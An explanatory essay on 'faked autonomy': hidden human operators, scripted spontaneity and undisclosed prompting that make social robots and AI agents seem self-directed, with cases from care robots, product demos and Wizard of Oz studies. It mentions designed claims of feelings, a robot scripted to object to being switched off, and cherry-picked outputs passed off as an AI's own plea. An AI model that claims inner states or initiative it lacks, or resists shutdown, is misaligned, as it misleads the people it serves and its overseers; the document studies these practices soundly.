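# Faked autonomy in social robots and AI agents, and when it should be disclosed

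## What counts as faked autonomy

Faked autonomy is behaviour that someone presents as a social robot's or AI agent's own, or designs to look that way, when a person, a script or a timer produced the part that looks self-directed. It occurs in care robots, companion dolls, laboratory experiments and online forums for AI programs.

Suppose a care robot in a nursing home rolls up to a resident, turns its face to her and says it felt like visiting. At least three things could have produced that. Someone in another room could have selected her on a tablet and typed the sentence. A timer could have triggered a line that a scriptwriter wrote a year ago. Or a language model (the type of AI program behind chatbots) could have processed input from the robot's camera and microphone and selected a visit from a short list of permitted actions. The resident would see and hear the same thing in every case.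 Asking the robot wouldn't help her much, since whatever produced the remark would also produce the answer.

Real systems come close to each of these. Robin, a four-foot robot from the Californian company Expper Technologies, works in children's wards and nursing homes. In September 2025 it was "about 30% autonomous" and a remote team controlled the rest, according to *Hospitals are leaning on an AI-powered therapy robot* (Golden, 2025). In Golden's account, Robin greeted a six-year-old leukaemia patient by name in a hospital corridor and remarked that it had been a while. His mother found it special "because she [Robin] remembered him". Either software or an operator may have recognised the boy, and his mother could not have known which from the greeting. The share of human control has probably fallen since. Expper's co-founder gave no new percentage in *How Robin, the robotic companion,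 keeps patients calm during hospital visits* (Wessling, 2026), but he said that AI can now handle most situations, though operators remain "behind the scenes".

### The terms

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or other social signals. It need not look human. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, gives the example of Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to people in a way some find soothing. The international standards body's definition of a robot requires "a degree of autonomy" (ISO, 2021), and a draft of the next edition lists a remotely operated manipulator as a device that does not fully meet the definition (ISO, 2025). Under these definitions, a care robot that could do nothing without a person steering it might not count as a robot.

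An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps using tools, messages or online accounts. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the field has no standard definition. It quotes OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which includes independence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which an agent is any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A program can meet that definition while a person approves every step, so one can infer very little about how a product behaves from the word "agent".

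Autonomy here means the degree to which a system selects and carries out its behaviour without a person directing it at the time. The phrase "at the time" means that human design and training don't reduce a system's autonomy. If they did, no artificial system could be autonomous. The word "selects" excludes a simple timer. When a recorded line plays at three o'clock, nobody is directing the machine, but the scriptwriter selected the line long before. ISO's definition makes a similar distinction by tying autonomy to the machine's current state and what it senses.

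Autonomy is also distinct from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and gives the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. That agent is highly autonomous but can do very little. An agent with many tools can do much more, but it has low autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask for feedback.

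Autonomy is faked only when a presenter or designer creates the false impression; an onlooker's mistake is not enough. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) distinguishes the agency a machine is presented as having from the agency people attribute to it. People readily anthropomorphise (attribute human characteristics to things that are not human). An owner may give a plain robot vacuum cleaner a name and a temper, for example, but nobody has faked anything. If the manufacturer programs it to say "I love to vacuum!", however, the manufacturer is presenting it as having agency. A robot whose operator stands in full view with a joystick isn't a case of faked autonomy, however lifelike its movements.

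### Who started it, who chose it, who could have stopped it

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlling undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user's part shrinks from directing everything at the lowest level to only watching at the highest.

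These scales are useful to designers but fit the nursing home badly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and the resident made none. She only observes, which looks like the top of the scale, but someone she can't see may be choosing every word. A single figure such as Robin's 30% is ambiguous, because it could refer to minutes, movements or sentences. It is more informative to ask of each action who started it, who chose its content, and who could have stopped or corrected it.

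"I felt like visiting" is a claim about who started the visit, and starting is often the least autonomous part. At the Massachusetts hospital, physicians, nurses and child life specialists decide which patients would benefit from a visit and in what order, according to *Helping Children Heal, Robin the Robot Enhances Care for Pediatric Patients*. In California, Golden watched a staff member read out the list of patients and how long to spend with each. If Robin told one of those children that it had felt like dropping in, that would be untrue even if software chose everything that followed.

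What prompts a robot to speak can be separate from what generates its words. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people worked through an escape room with a robot that could talk and help solve puzzles. In one version, a timer prompted the robot to speak whenever 90 seconds had passed without any interaction, and a language model generated the words it used to ask how they were getting on and whether it could help. The paper says the robot addressed people "autonomously", which is a fair description of how it produced the wording but overstates its autonomy in when to speak.

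*Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (Liu, Vu and Liu, 2026) describes nearly the reverse case. Its prototype uses a language model to turn speech into one of five permitted actions: follow, go to a place, alert staff, fetch something or stop. A person starts the action by saying, for example, "I'm thirsty", and the model infers that the robot should fetch something. The robot carried out the right action in 84 of 90 spoken trials, compared with 44 for a system that matched keywords. The designers fixed the five actions, but the model does choose among them. The robot can also act without a request. A second model monitors the camera feed for falls, and if it detects one, the robot stops its current task and alerts staff. An observer who sees only one of these behaviours and generalises from it will therefore misjudge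 the other.

Self-starting social behaviour is also possible now. The review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes robots that use language models to open an interaction because of what they have inferred about the situation. A robot in 2026 could, in a limited sense, have picked the resident itself. (Whether it "felt like" anything is a separate matter.)

The power to stop or correct an action varies just as much. ISO's draft describes a semi-autonomous mode in which a person can override the program, for example to steer, or the program can override the person, for example to avoid a collision. In Liu and colleagues' robot, software checks each command the model generates and blocks the invalid ones. With AI agents, the usual choice is between approving each step and being able to interrupt. Anthropic studied users of its coding agent in late 2025 and early 2026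 and found that newcomers let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

That last arrangement seems compatible with real autonomy. If a supervisor could have vetoed an action but let it pass, the system still selected it. Whether autonomy has been faked depends mostly on who started the action and who chose its content, and above all on which of these the audience has been led to believe the machine did. The ability to intervene matters more for responsibility, since a person who could have corrected a remark and didn't is partly responsible for it.

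### Three ways of faking it

The oldest way to fake autonomy is to have a hidden operator control the machine live while onlookers believe it is automatic. Remote control counts as faked autonomy when the machine's design or presentation hides the operator's role from the audience. It is not deceptive in itself. ISO's examples of teleoperation include bomb disposal and surgery, where everyone involved expects a person at the controls.

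Scripted spontaneity is pre-programmed or timer-driven behaviour designed to look like the system's own impulse, with nobody operating the system at the time. Hyodol, a South Korean companion doll for older people living alone, greets its owner with "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The head of the company, Kim Ji-hee, wrote that greeting herself and wanted it to be the warmest welcome in the world, according to Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026). The doll had not been aware of time passing. An earlier account, *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*, describes a motion sensor in the chest that prompts the doll to start talking when the owner moves about or goes out, and touch sensors that trigger lines like "where have you been". The 2026 article calls the doll's requests for a pat on the head or a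 shared snack "spontaneous", which shows that the design can convince a reporter. Hyodol can also converse through ChatGPT, and it delivers scripted and generated speech in the same voice. The company says about 14,500 of the dolls are in use.

People can fake an AI agent's autonomy more subtly by prompting it or selecting its outputs without disclosing that they did so. The model writes the words, but a person told it what to write about or picked one striking output from many, and the audience takes the result for the agent's own initiative. This became a public issue with Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes the basic difficulty, which is that an agent's owner could tell it to post at any moment, and the post would look like any other. Selection is even harder to detect. Someone who runs a model fifty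 times and publishes the one reply that reads like a plea for freedom has misled people about the model, even though the model wrote every word.

Not all human influence is fakery, though, and the line between them is blurred on Moltbook. People write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, which 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls "delegated agency". In the experiment reported in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a scheduled job woke each agent every 20 minutes, and the agent then followed a seven-step routine that people had written. The model still composed its own replies, and 10a Labs notes that agents respond to one another in ways no single person controls. Li counts agents that post at regular intervals as autonomous, because regularity suggests that nobody stepped in. This is a reasonable test for live prompting,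 but it doesn't show that an agent decided to visit the site, because a timer started each visit.

### The opposite deception

Faked autonomy differs from the more familiar worry that an AI is being passed off as a human. A customer who believes that a chatbot is a clerk called Emma is wrong about what she is dealing with. The nursing-home resident knows that she is facing a robot but is mistaken about where its behaviour comes from.

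Most disclosure rules were written for cases like Emma's, where people may not know they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as Babel and colleagues summarise it, requires clear disclosure when people interact with AI. Detection research has had the same focus. Li observes that methods for finding bots on social media assume the task is to tell bots from humans, so they don't help on a site where every account is supposed to be a bot.

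A resident would learn nothing new from a notice reading "this is an AI" on a scripted robot, and if the robot has a hidden operator, the notice could make the deception worse. Staff at the Massachusetts hospital have found that children tell Robin things they may be too insecure to tell their families or the care team. A child who does that may be confiding in an adult stranger who is operating the robot.

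### From the Turk to the Wizard of Oz

Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed his chess-playing Turk at the Habsburg court in Vienna in 1770. It was a life-sized figure in Turkish dress, seated at a cabinet. Before play, the exhibitor opened the cabinet doors so that the audience could inspect the clockwork. A skilled chess player hid inside on a sliding seat and worked the figure's arm. The Turk toured Europe and later the United States. Many spectators suspected a trick, including Edgar Allan Poe. He argued in 1836 that there was a man in the box, partly because he mistakenly believed that a true machine would never lose.

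ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, had no hidden human operator. The program searched a typed sentence for keywords and used stored rules to turn it into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum published an account of how it worked in 1966. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA showed almost no initiative, so it is at most a borderline case of faked autonomy. But it demonstrated that a script can lead people to treat a program as someone who understands them, and that knowing about the script doesn't reliably prevent this.

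Researchers turned the Turk's arrangement into a method called the Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person does the work of a system that participants believe is automatic. This lets a team test a design before building it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) traces the name to 1982 and to the novel in which the wizard turns out to be a man behind a curtain working a machine. Earlier teams used plainer labels, such as "experimenter in the loop".

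Anyone who asked whether the Turk had really chosen its move could be sure that it had not, even without knowing how the trick worked. The answer is less certain now that some agents carry out long tasks with nobody directing each step and some robots do decide when to speak. A single product can combine real and staged initiative. This raises the question of whether a system may simulate self-direction that it lacks and, whether or not it may, what people who interact with it must be told.

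## Hidden human operators in research and product demonstrations

Researchers who have a hidden person operate a robot usually publish some description of their method, so their studies are the best record of how this kind of faked autonomy works. Companies have used similar setups to demonstrate products, but they have tended to explain them later and less fully, often because a reporter or a viewer asked.

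### A session from the operator's side

In 2019, Porcheron and colleagues, a British team, studied how people who work in a laboratory would phrase spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner couldn't understand speech, so a human operator interpreted the orders. The team reconstructs parts of the sessions almost second by second from video and a recording of the operator's screen.

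Two researchers ran each session. One stood with the participant in the middle of the room, explained that the vacuum cleaner answered to "robovac", and talked them through five cleaning tasks. The other, the wizard, sat in the same room with a laptop and passed for an observer. The wizard could see and hear everything without a camera or microphone. A portable speaker on top of the vacuum cleaner supplied its voice. The researchers told the 21 participants that the vacuum cleaner was voice-controlled and didn't reveal the wizard's role during the study.

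When one participant said "robovac, move forward and clean", the wizard (the hidden operator) selected a canned reply, "Ok, I will clean [zone] now", typed "forward" into the gap and pressed enter. With the other hand, the wizard tapped the start button in the manufacturer's ordinary app on an iPad. The voice answered a little over four seconds after the order, and the machine beeped and rolled out of its dock. The robot had some autonomy, since it found its own way around the patch of dirt, but the wizard understood the order and chose the reply.

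Delay was a constant problem. The app could take around 30 seconds to accept a new cleaning zone, far too long for a robot that was supposed to be listening. Pilot sessions had shown that people usually pick the nearest patch of dirt first, so the wizard selected that patch while the other researcher was still explaining the task. The robot could lose track of its position if it halted in the middle of the room, so when a participant told it to stop, the wizard pressed the button that sends it home. This made the robot pause for about half a minute before setting off, so it appeared to have obeyed.

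The wizard was unprepared for some requests. A participant who had just stopped the robot told it, "I'm going to direct you to a new area to clean." The wizard had been about to play "I will return to my base" but played "Sorry, I don't understand your request" instead. Under the team's own script, "Where should I clean?" was probably the better answer, and Porcheron and colleagues concede that this could count as a wizard error. The participant had no way to know that a person had made it. Later in the same session, the robot stalled. The researcher beside the participant remarked that it seemed to be having a problem, and the wizard typed "I have a problem" for it to say. The participant heard the robot report a fault, but the line was also a message from the wizard to the other researcher.

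Controlling a humanoid's whole body live takes more equipment. *I Am the Robot* (Thunberg, Alissandrakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality system for Pepper, a humanoid on a wheeled base that has been widely used in research for a decade. The operator stands in another room wearing a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras with some depth and plays the sound around it. When the operator takes a step, Pepper rolls the same distance. It copies the operator's arm and head movements, and its body turns once the operator's head has turned more than 45 degrees. In the team's test, nothing was prerecorded, but the operator could answer only by moving. People asked Pepper to nod, shake its head, spin around, go to a chair and come back, and hit an object hanging from the ceiling.

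Ten of the 11 people who met this Pepper said afterwards that it was autonomous. The operators rated the picture quality as poor (1.8 out of 5) and noticed a delay between their own movements and the robot's (3.7 out of 5 for a long delay). People may mistake such a lag in a robot for processing time. The sample was tiny and consisted of students and staff with little experience of robots, so the exact proportion means little, but the result does suggest that a robot can seem autonomous without speech or smooth control.

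### What participants are told, and when

Researchers need participants to believe the robot is autonomous only until the data are collected. In the vacuum study, the team truthfully said it wanted to learn how people instruct a robot, and misled participants only about how the robot worked. Thunberg and colleagues used a standard scale of negative attitudes toward robots but removed an item about feeling nervous when operating a robot in front of other people, because it might have given the set-up away. Participants signed consent forms before the session. Afterwards they answered the question about autonomy, and then the researchers told them about the operator.

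That order is sensible if the aim is to find out what people believed. It also means that they consented without knowing the fact most likely to matter to them, which is why the debriefing is so important. Porcheron and colleagues report that an ethics committee approved their study but describe no debriefing. There may well have been one, perhaps left out because their paper is about how researchers keep the fiction going. But a reader can't tell whether the 21 participants ever learned who had been answering them.

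Thunberg and colleagues also asked the ten operators how they felt about being hidden from the user. On average, they were fairly comfortable with the user not knowing (3.9 out of 5) and somewhat more comfortable with the user finding out afterwards (4.4).

### Findings about robots, or about disguised people

Researchers accept these problems mainly because testing a design this way is cheaper than building it first. In the vacuum study, "move" wasn't on the list of valid commands until a participant used it. A finished product would have failed to respond, but the wizard accepted the command from everyone from then on.

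Researchers also commonly use hidden operators because robots can't yet do what they want to study. Thunberg and colleagues still give this reason in 2026, citing complex social behaviour in real time. The reason is weaker than it used to be for conversation alone, because language models can now generate much of the dialogue. It has probably weakened least for studies of young children. Kory Westlund and Breazeal note in *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots* (2016) that hidden operators are especially common in studies of children because speech recognition works less well for them.

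A robot operated by a wizard has a person's hearing, timing and tact. If participants warm to it, the researchers may have learned how people respond to a disguised person rather than to a robot. This hardly affects the vacuum study's main result, because the participants chose their first words before the wizard had done anything. In a study of trust or attachment, though, the wizard's social skill is part of what the researchers are measuring, and perhaps no robot on sale has it.

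Operators also differ from one another, and the same operator can vary from hour to hour. The participant who got "Sorry, I don't understand your request" encountered a slightly less capable robot than a quicker operator would have produced. Porcheron and colleagues tried to limit this variation by writing each improvised decision on a sticky note so that later participants would get the same treatment.

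Thunberg and colleagues, however, provide a small piece of evidence that a hidden operator doesn't automatically make a robot seem more human, at least when the operator can't talk. Their users' ratings of Pepper, including a low 2.0 out of 5 for human-likeness, resembled ratings from earlier studies of the same robot. This evidence would be stronger if it were clear that the robots in those studies had run autonomously.

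The usual remedy is to restrict the wizard to what the planned system could plausibly do, and to report what the wizard did. The roboticist Laurel Riek reviewed the published studies in 2012 and found that many included little about the wizard's training or mistakes. Riek recommended reporting both, along with what the wizard knew about the hypothesis. Eight years later, Porcheron and colleagues were still complaining that papers describe their use of the method "somewhat cursorily". Without those details, readers cannot work out how much of a result is due to the robot.

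### Children and care-home residents

Preschool children, unlike adults in a university laboratory, can't guess that an experiment may not be what it seems. Kory Westlund and Breazeal's short workshop paper *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots* (2015) describes two episodes from their own field, one in which children told secrets to robots and one involving deception about a robot's agency. It raises questions about privacy, trust and the deception built into Wizard of Oz studies. The two episodes are connected because even if a debriefing corrects a child's idea of the robot, the operator has already heard the child's secret.

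In MIT Media Lab's *Making new (robot) friends*, Kory Westlund describes being a robot's hidden operator. In 2013 Kory Westlund hid in a kitchenette at a Boston preschool with a laptop, headphones and a microphone, while 17 children across the hall took turns telling a small fluffy robot called Mox about their favourite animals. Kory Westlund answered each child with a fact about the animal, and software raised the pitch of the operator's voice and played it through the robot. The hard part was talking at a normal pace while hearing the same words come back through the headphones two seconds late.

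The team later told the children that a person had been controlling Mox, showed them the control screen, and let each child try making the robot pull faces. One boy then asked if he could teach the robot to make a paper aeroplane. When Kory Westlund asked whether he meant teaching the person who controlled it, he said he meant the robot.

Kory Westlund is not sure this means the explanation failed, and suggests that children may understand it fully but have a different idea from adults of what a robot is. Either way, the debriefing gave the boy the right facts without changing whom he wanted to play with. This is only an anecdote, and experiments that reveal the operator are a better test of what disclosure does.

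A German project shows how the method can shift from research to persuasion. In 2017 a group at the University of Siegen built a simple web page for controlling the Pepper robot while they worked on a proper app, and they kept using it. *Wizard of Oz*, by Manavi, Carros and colleagues, describes the page as having buttons for movement and greetings, about 20 pre-written phrases, and a box where the researcher can type anything for the robot to say, which it does almost immediately. The page doesn't connect to the robot's camera or microphone, and the operator usually sits in the same room.

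Manavi and colleagues say they "often" used this set-up to impress older adults in care homes and show them the fun side of the robot. The residents kept talking to the robot and even came to like it. The group acknowledges that this raises a worry about manipulating people into liking the robot. That worry seems right to me, because what the residents liked was partly the work of a researcher at a keyboard.

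The other main use of hidden operators was with children. Pepper often failed to hear small girls, even when they spoke clearly, and commercial speech recognition from Google and Microsoft didn't help. A researcher would listen instead and type the robot's reply, telling the child she had done a great job. This was kind because it kept the girls from feeling ignored in front of a group, but it also hid from them that the robot often couldn't hear them.

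Manavi and colleagues recommend telling users about the method and getting their agreement. They say they have always been transparent with the care homes, but also that they declare the method in most cases and sometimes use it spontaneously to keep a conversation going. Both statements can be true if the home knows about the method in general but the person talking to the robot doesn't know it is being used at that moment. They argue that sitting in the same room helps because residents and staff can see what the researcher is doing, but seeing the researcher doesn't always reveal their role. The wizard in the vacuum study also sat in plain view, and the set-up relied on participants taking the person with the laptop for an observer.

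They think the method is easier to defend when it is used in a research project rather than a finished product, when it is used among people who know the operator, and when the operator only fills occasional gaps. Product demonstrations often meet none of these conditions.

### Product demonstrations

When Tesla introduced its first humanoid robot in August 2021, Elon Musk brought a dancer in a tight suit on stage to represent it. He told the audience straight afterwards that it obviously wasn't real, so few people can have left believing they had seen a robot.

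At Tesla's event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus humanoids walked among the guests, danced, served drinks and chatted. Musk had announced that the robots would walk among the crowd, and he presented this as better than a canned video. Some guests asked the robots how much of this was AI. One robot replied that a human was assisting it that day, while another wouldn't say. Reporters established within days that staff had controlled many of the interactions remotely, although the robots walked largely under their own software. People had therefore supplied the conversation, which is what would most suggest a mind. The operator who admitted this behaved well, but the answer reached only those who asked or later saw the clip.

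1X has been more open about its household humanoid, NEO. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) collects the record. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, a voice explained that it belonged to "a remote operator in a different room in the building", and the newspaper's video showed that a person with a headset and controllers was doing the work. Reacting to that test, the reviewer Marques Brownlee said 1X had labelled two scenes as autonomous, one of NEO getting the door and one of it putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied the same day that everything the company's video portrayed as AI was fully autonomous, and that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026.

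The labels are a disclosure, but an indirect one, because viewers have to notice which scenes are labeled and infer that the others may have had an operator. The company's X post of the launch video has had more than 69 million impressions, and its text includes no label. 1X now describes NEO as autonomous "by default", with a human "Expert" whom owners can schedule to guide it through chores it doesn't know.

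In June 2026 the Swedish startup Qualia released a polished promotional video that used no real robot. Spider's Web's *Pokazali "robota" przyszłości. Bardzo szybko musieli się tłumaczyć* (2026) describes the video, in which a humanoid walks into a modern kitchen and washes the dishes. Viewers noticed that it moved too gracefully and wore fabric, which would interfere with a robot's cooling and sensors. When someone on X asked what the robot was, the founder, Fabian Kerj, answered that it wasn't a real one and that Qualia builds training infrastructure rather than hardware. He added that the company had got people's attention. Unlike a demonstration with a remotely controlled robot, the video didn't show what any robot's body could do, and a Reddit user pointed out that it couldn't demonstrate the company's software either.

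On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked whether ten videos from six robot makers disclosed how the robot was controlled. The American company Figure stated that the robot was autonomous in all three of its videos. AGIBOT partly labelled its one video. Boston Dynamics, in three videos, and Unitree and UBTECH, in one each, didn't state whether the robot was autonomous. The tenth video, from 1X, had no captions to check. None of the companies stated in these videos when a person was steering.

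Ten videos are too few to represent the industry, and a missing label doesn't prove that there was an operator. Unitree labels some of its other posts "Fully Autonomous", but Token Runner could not confirm whether the company's unlabelled launch film used remote control. A label is also only the manufacturer's claim. Still, the count shows that many viewers get no help in telling autonomous robots from remotely operated ones.

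Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* cites the robotics researcher Dipam Patel, who advises being very skeptical of a demonstration unless the company or a research paper explicitly states that the robot is completely autonomous. That's a good rule of thumb, though remote control isn't the only thing companies can leave out. The journalist James Vincent told Science Friday that they also edit their videos selectively. He repeated a term used by Nvidia's director of robotics, "blind gymnast", for a robot that does a perfect backflip but can't adapt to its surroundings.

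An accurate "autonomous" label can still mislead if the video shows only one lucky take. Figure reports that its newest model succeeded in 56% of attempts in 30 homes that were new to it, counting any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety as a failure. Those are the company's own figures, but a buyer can learn much more from them than from the word "autonomous" on a video of one success, which would look the same if the success rate were 99%.

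Demonstrations are more misleading when the robot looks human. Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a dancing person can do, and that many startups "kind of prey on that" to raise money. Investors can be misled as well as the public, and American prosecutors have charged a founder over human labour passed off as AI.

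### What the defence of remote operation covers

Engineers have good reasons to put a person at the controls, and remote operation can be an achievement in itself. In *Humanoid Robots Just Performed Surgery Using Standard Medical Tools*, Phelan (2026) reports that two remotely operated humanoids removed a gallbladder from a living animal with ordinary surgical instruments. Even with people guiding them, the robots' hands had to be precise enough for surgery.

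Many robots also learn from human operators. An operator performs a chore through the robot, the system records the camera images and the movements, and a model trains on the recordings until it can attempt the chore itself. Mobile ALOHA, a Stanford robot that became famous in early 2024 for sautéing shrimp, was built around this idea. Hickman (2024) acknowledges in *Meet the robot that can sauté shrimp* that some of the tasks in the robot's videos weren't autonomous. The Wall Street Journal also explained NEO's operators as a way to collect training data, and Thunberg and colleagues now list this among the uses of a wizard. Another argument for operators is safety, since a person can take over when a robot in someone's home gets into trouble.

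These reasons for using an operator don't justify hiding one. The recordings are just as useful for training if the audience knows who made them, and captioning the gallbladder operation "remotely operated" would not diminish it. At a product launch, concealment protects only the audience's impression of the product. In a Wizard of Oz study, it has a research purpose, because participants might speak differently to a machine if they knew that a person was listening.

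Telling the customer also does not ensure that everyone who encounters the robot knows a person is controlling it. Someone who schedules a 1X Expert to help NEO with the laundry will know, but a visiting friend or a child who comes home early may not.

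## How scripted behaviour comes to look self-directed

A machine can seem to act on impulse even when nobody is operating it. The methods are mostly simple. Designers add small movements during pauses, make the timing irregular, have the machine send unprompted messages, and write lines in which it claims to want or miss something.

### Breathing, glancing and hesitating

A humanoid that stands still between tasks can look as if it has crashed. The software for Pepper and a smaller humanoid called Nao therefore includes a breathing motion. A programmer sets the rate and depth of the breaths, and the robot's upper body sways gently around a resting position until the next command. It sways the same way whether or not anyone is in the room.

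Gaze is harder to fake because it has to follow someone. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that a robot can make people feel it is paying attention when it is only tracking a face. The camera locates the face, and the motors turn the head until the face is centred in the image. Their other example is a robot that clears restaurant tables and hesitates before it takes a plate. The pause gives diners time to react, but it also makes the robot look unsure, even though the pause isn't caused by uncertainty.

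Designers can also copy the irregularity of human movement. In the experiment described in *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, a humanoid robot called iCub appeared to play solitaire on a laptop and occasionally turned towards a second screen showing videos, as a distracted person might. In one version, the robot reproduced the varied head and eye movements that the researchers had recorded from a person in an earlier experiment. In the other, it repeated a single pattern.

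Esposito, Rossi and colleagues write in *RoboLeaks* that people tend to credit a robot with its own desires or plans when it glances briefly at an object, seemingly by accident. They propose adding such "leaks" to robots deliberately.

### A random timer

Suppose a care robot is programmed to look up at random intervals averaging 20 seconds. After each look, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and waits −20 ln(u) seconds before the next one. (The natural logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the wait positive.) A draw of 0.9 gives a wait of about 2 seconds, 0.5 gives about 14, and 0.1 gives about 46.

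Under this formula, about 63% of gaps are shorter than the 20-second average, and about 5% last longer than a minute. The formula is also memoryless, meaning that however long the robot has gone without looking up, the expected wait is still another 20 seconds. A resident sitting with the robot could pick up a fixed 20-second rhythm within a few minutes, but random gaps have no rhythm for her to learn.

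Some of the robot's movements will also look like reactions by chance. The robot has about a 14% chance of looking up within any particular three seconds. If the resident makes ten remarks during a visit, spaced more than three seconds apart, there is a 78% chance that it looks up within three seconds of at least one of them. She may well remember that look as a spontaneous response to what she said, even though the program hasn't processed any of her words.

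A real product would probably combine the timer with other software. The designer might set a minimum gap between looks, since two in two seconds could resemble a twitch, and add face tracking so that the robot turns towards whoever is there. The direction of the look would then depend on where the resident is, but its timing would still come from a random number. It would be wrong to call such a look entirely fake, because it is partly responsive.

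### Messages after a silence

Companion apps can do much the same with text. The app stores the time of the user's last message, and a scheduled job checks how long ago that was. When the gap passes a set limit, the app sends a notification. The wording can come from a template or from a language model given the user's name and the last few conversations.

A user might mention a job interview to an app and then not open it for two days. Her phone then lights up with "I've been thinking about you. How did the interview go?" During those two days the app only checked the clock, and no program was thinking about her. A language model may have written this relevant, well-worded question, but it started work only a moment before the message arrived.

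Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message users first. Meta's rules allowed a follow-up only within 14 days of a conversation, and only if the user had sent the chatbot at least five messages in that time. If the user didn't answer the first follow-up, the chatbot was not to send another. These limits are considerate, but a user who ignored the message might think the chatbot had chosen to leave them alone, when it was following a rule Meta had set for everybody.

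Other systems do process information before they speak up. OpenAI's Pulse feature, introduced in September 2025, researches topics overnight based on a user's chats and presents the results in the morning. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes a chatbot for group conversations that drafts possible remarks in the background, rates how strong a reason it has to make each one, and speaks when the rating is high enough. In user tests, it seemed more humanlike and intelligent than earlier designs and took turns better. Its initiative is more real than that of the interview message, because the model selects both the moment and the remark. But the tests only compared ways of taking the initiative, so they don't show how a message that a model chose to send compares with an identical one sent by a timer.

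### Claims of wanting and missing

The most direct method is to have the machine talk about its inner life. Babel and colleagues distinguish systems that only imply an inner state from systems that claim one outright. An exercise coach that tells its user "I believe in you! Keep going!" belongs to the first group. For the second, they imagine a system that tries to prevent a suicide by telling someone "I will miss you if you die".

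An experiment on switching off a robot gives a good example of how to write such lines. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) scripted the same conversation for a Nao robot in a social and a functional version. If a participant preferred pizza to pasta, the functional robot noted the choice and moved on, while the social one said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. Before a break, the functional robot announced that another task would follow the questionnaires, while the social one said it was "already looking forward" to carrying on. When asking about plans for Saturday, the social robot mentioned that Saturday was its birthday and that it hoped for many presents.

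Both versions took the participant through the same tasks. The designers only added a past, some preferences and some expectations, using a sentence or two each time.

### Why people see a mind in movement

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed that simple scripted movement can look self-directed. They made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel showed it to three groups of undergraduate women.

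The 34 women in the first group only had to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but she too called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others all described living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a woman.

Heider and Simmel asked the second group, of 36 women, to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Because the women were told to see people, their doing so is not evidence that the film suggested them, but their agreement about the characters is informative. All but one described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. Almost any lively movement seems able to suggest an agent,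 while the details of who hits, follows or retreats seem to determine which kind of agent people see.

The women could describe a cardboard triangle as angry without believing that it was. Describing something as if it had a mind is easier than believing that it has one, and the distinction matters for nearly every experiment in this field. Heider and Simmel had also scripted the shapes' behaviour. They staged a fight and a chase, and the women recognised both.

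People may attribute minds to machines because they want to predict what happens around them, and a mind is an easy explanation when they can't. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a car. Drivers don't think about a car's motives when it starts, but they get angry with it when it won't.

*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) summarises five tests of this idea that Waytz, Epley and colleagues published in 2010. In the first, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to credit them with minds. That is only a correlation, and people who already treat their computer as a person may remember its failures better. The next three are more convincing because they compared predictable gadgets and robots with unpredictable ones. People attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones, and brain regions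 involved in thinking about other minds became more active. In the fifth, everyone watched the same kind of robot video, but those paid to predict what the robot would do anthropomorphised it more, so wanting to predict it was enough to produce the effect.

In another study, people wrote about a puppy, a moving alarm clock, a humanoid robot and some animated shapes. They felt they understood the things they had described in human terms better than those they had described objectively. Waytz notes that this may only be an illusion of control. The chapter gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show that a slightly erratic robot will seem much more like a person.

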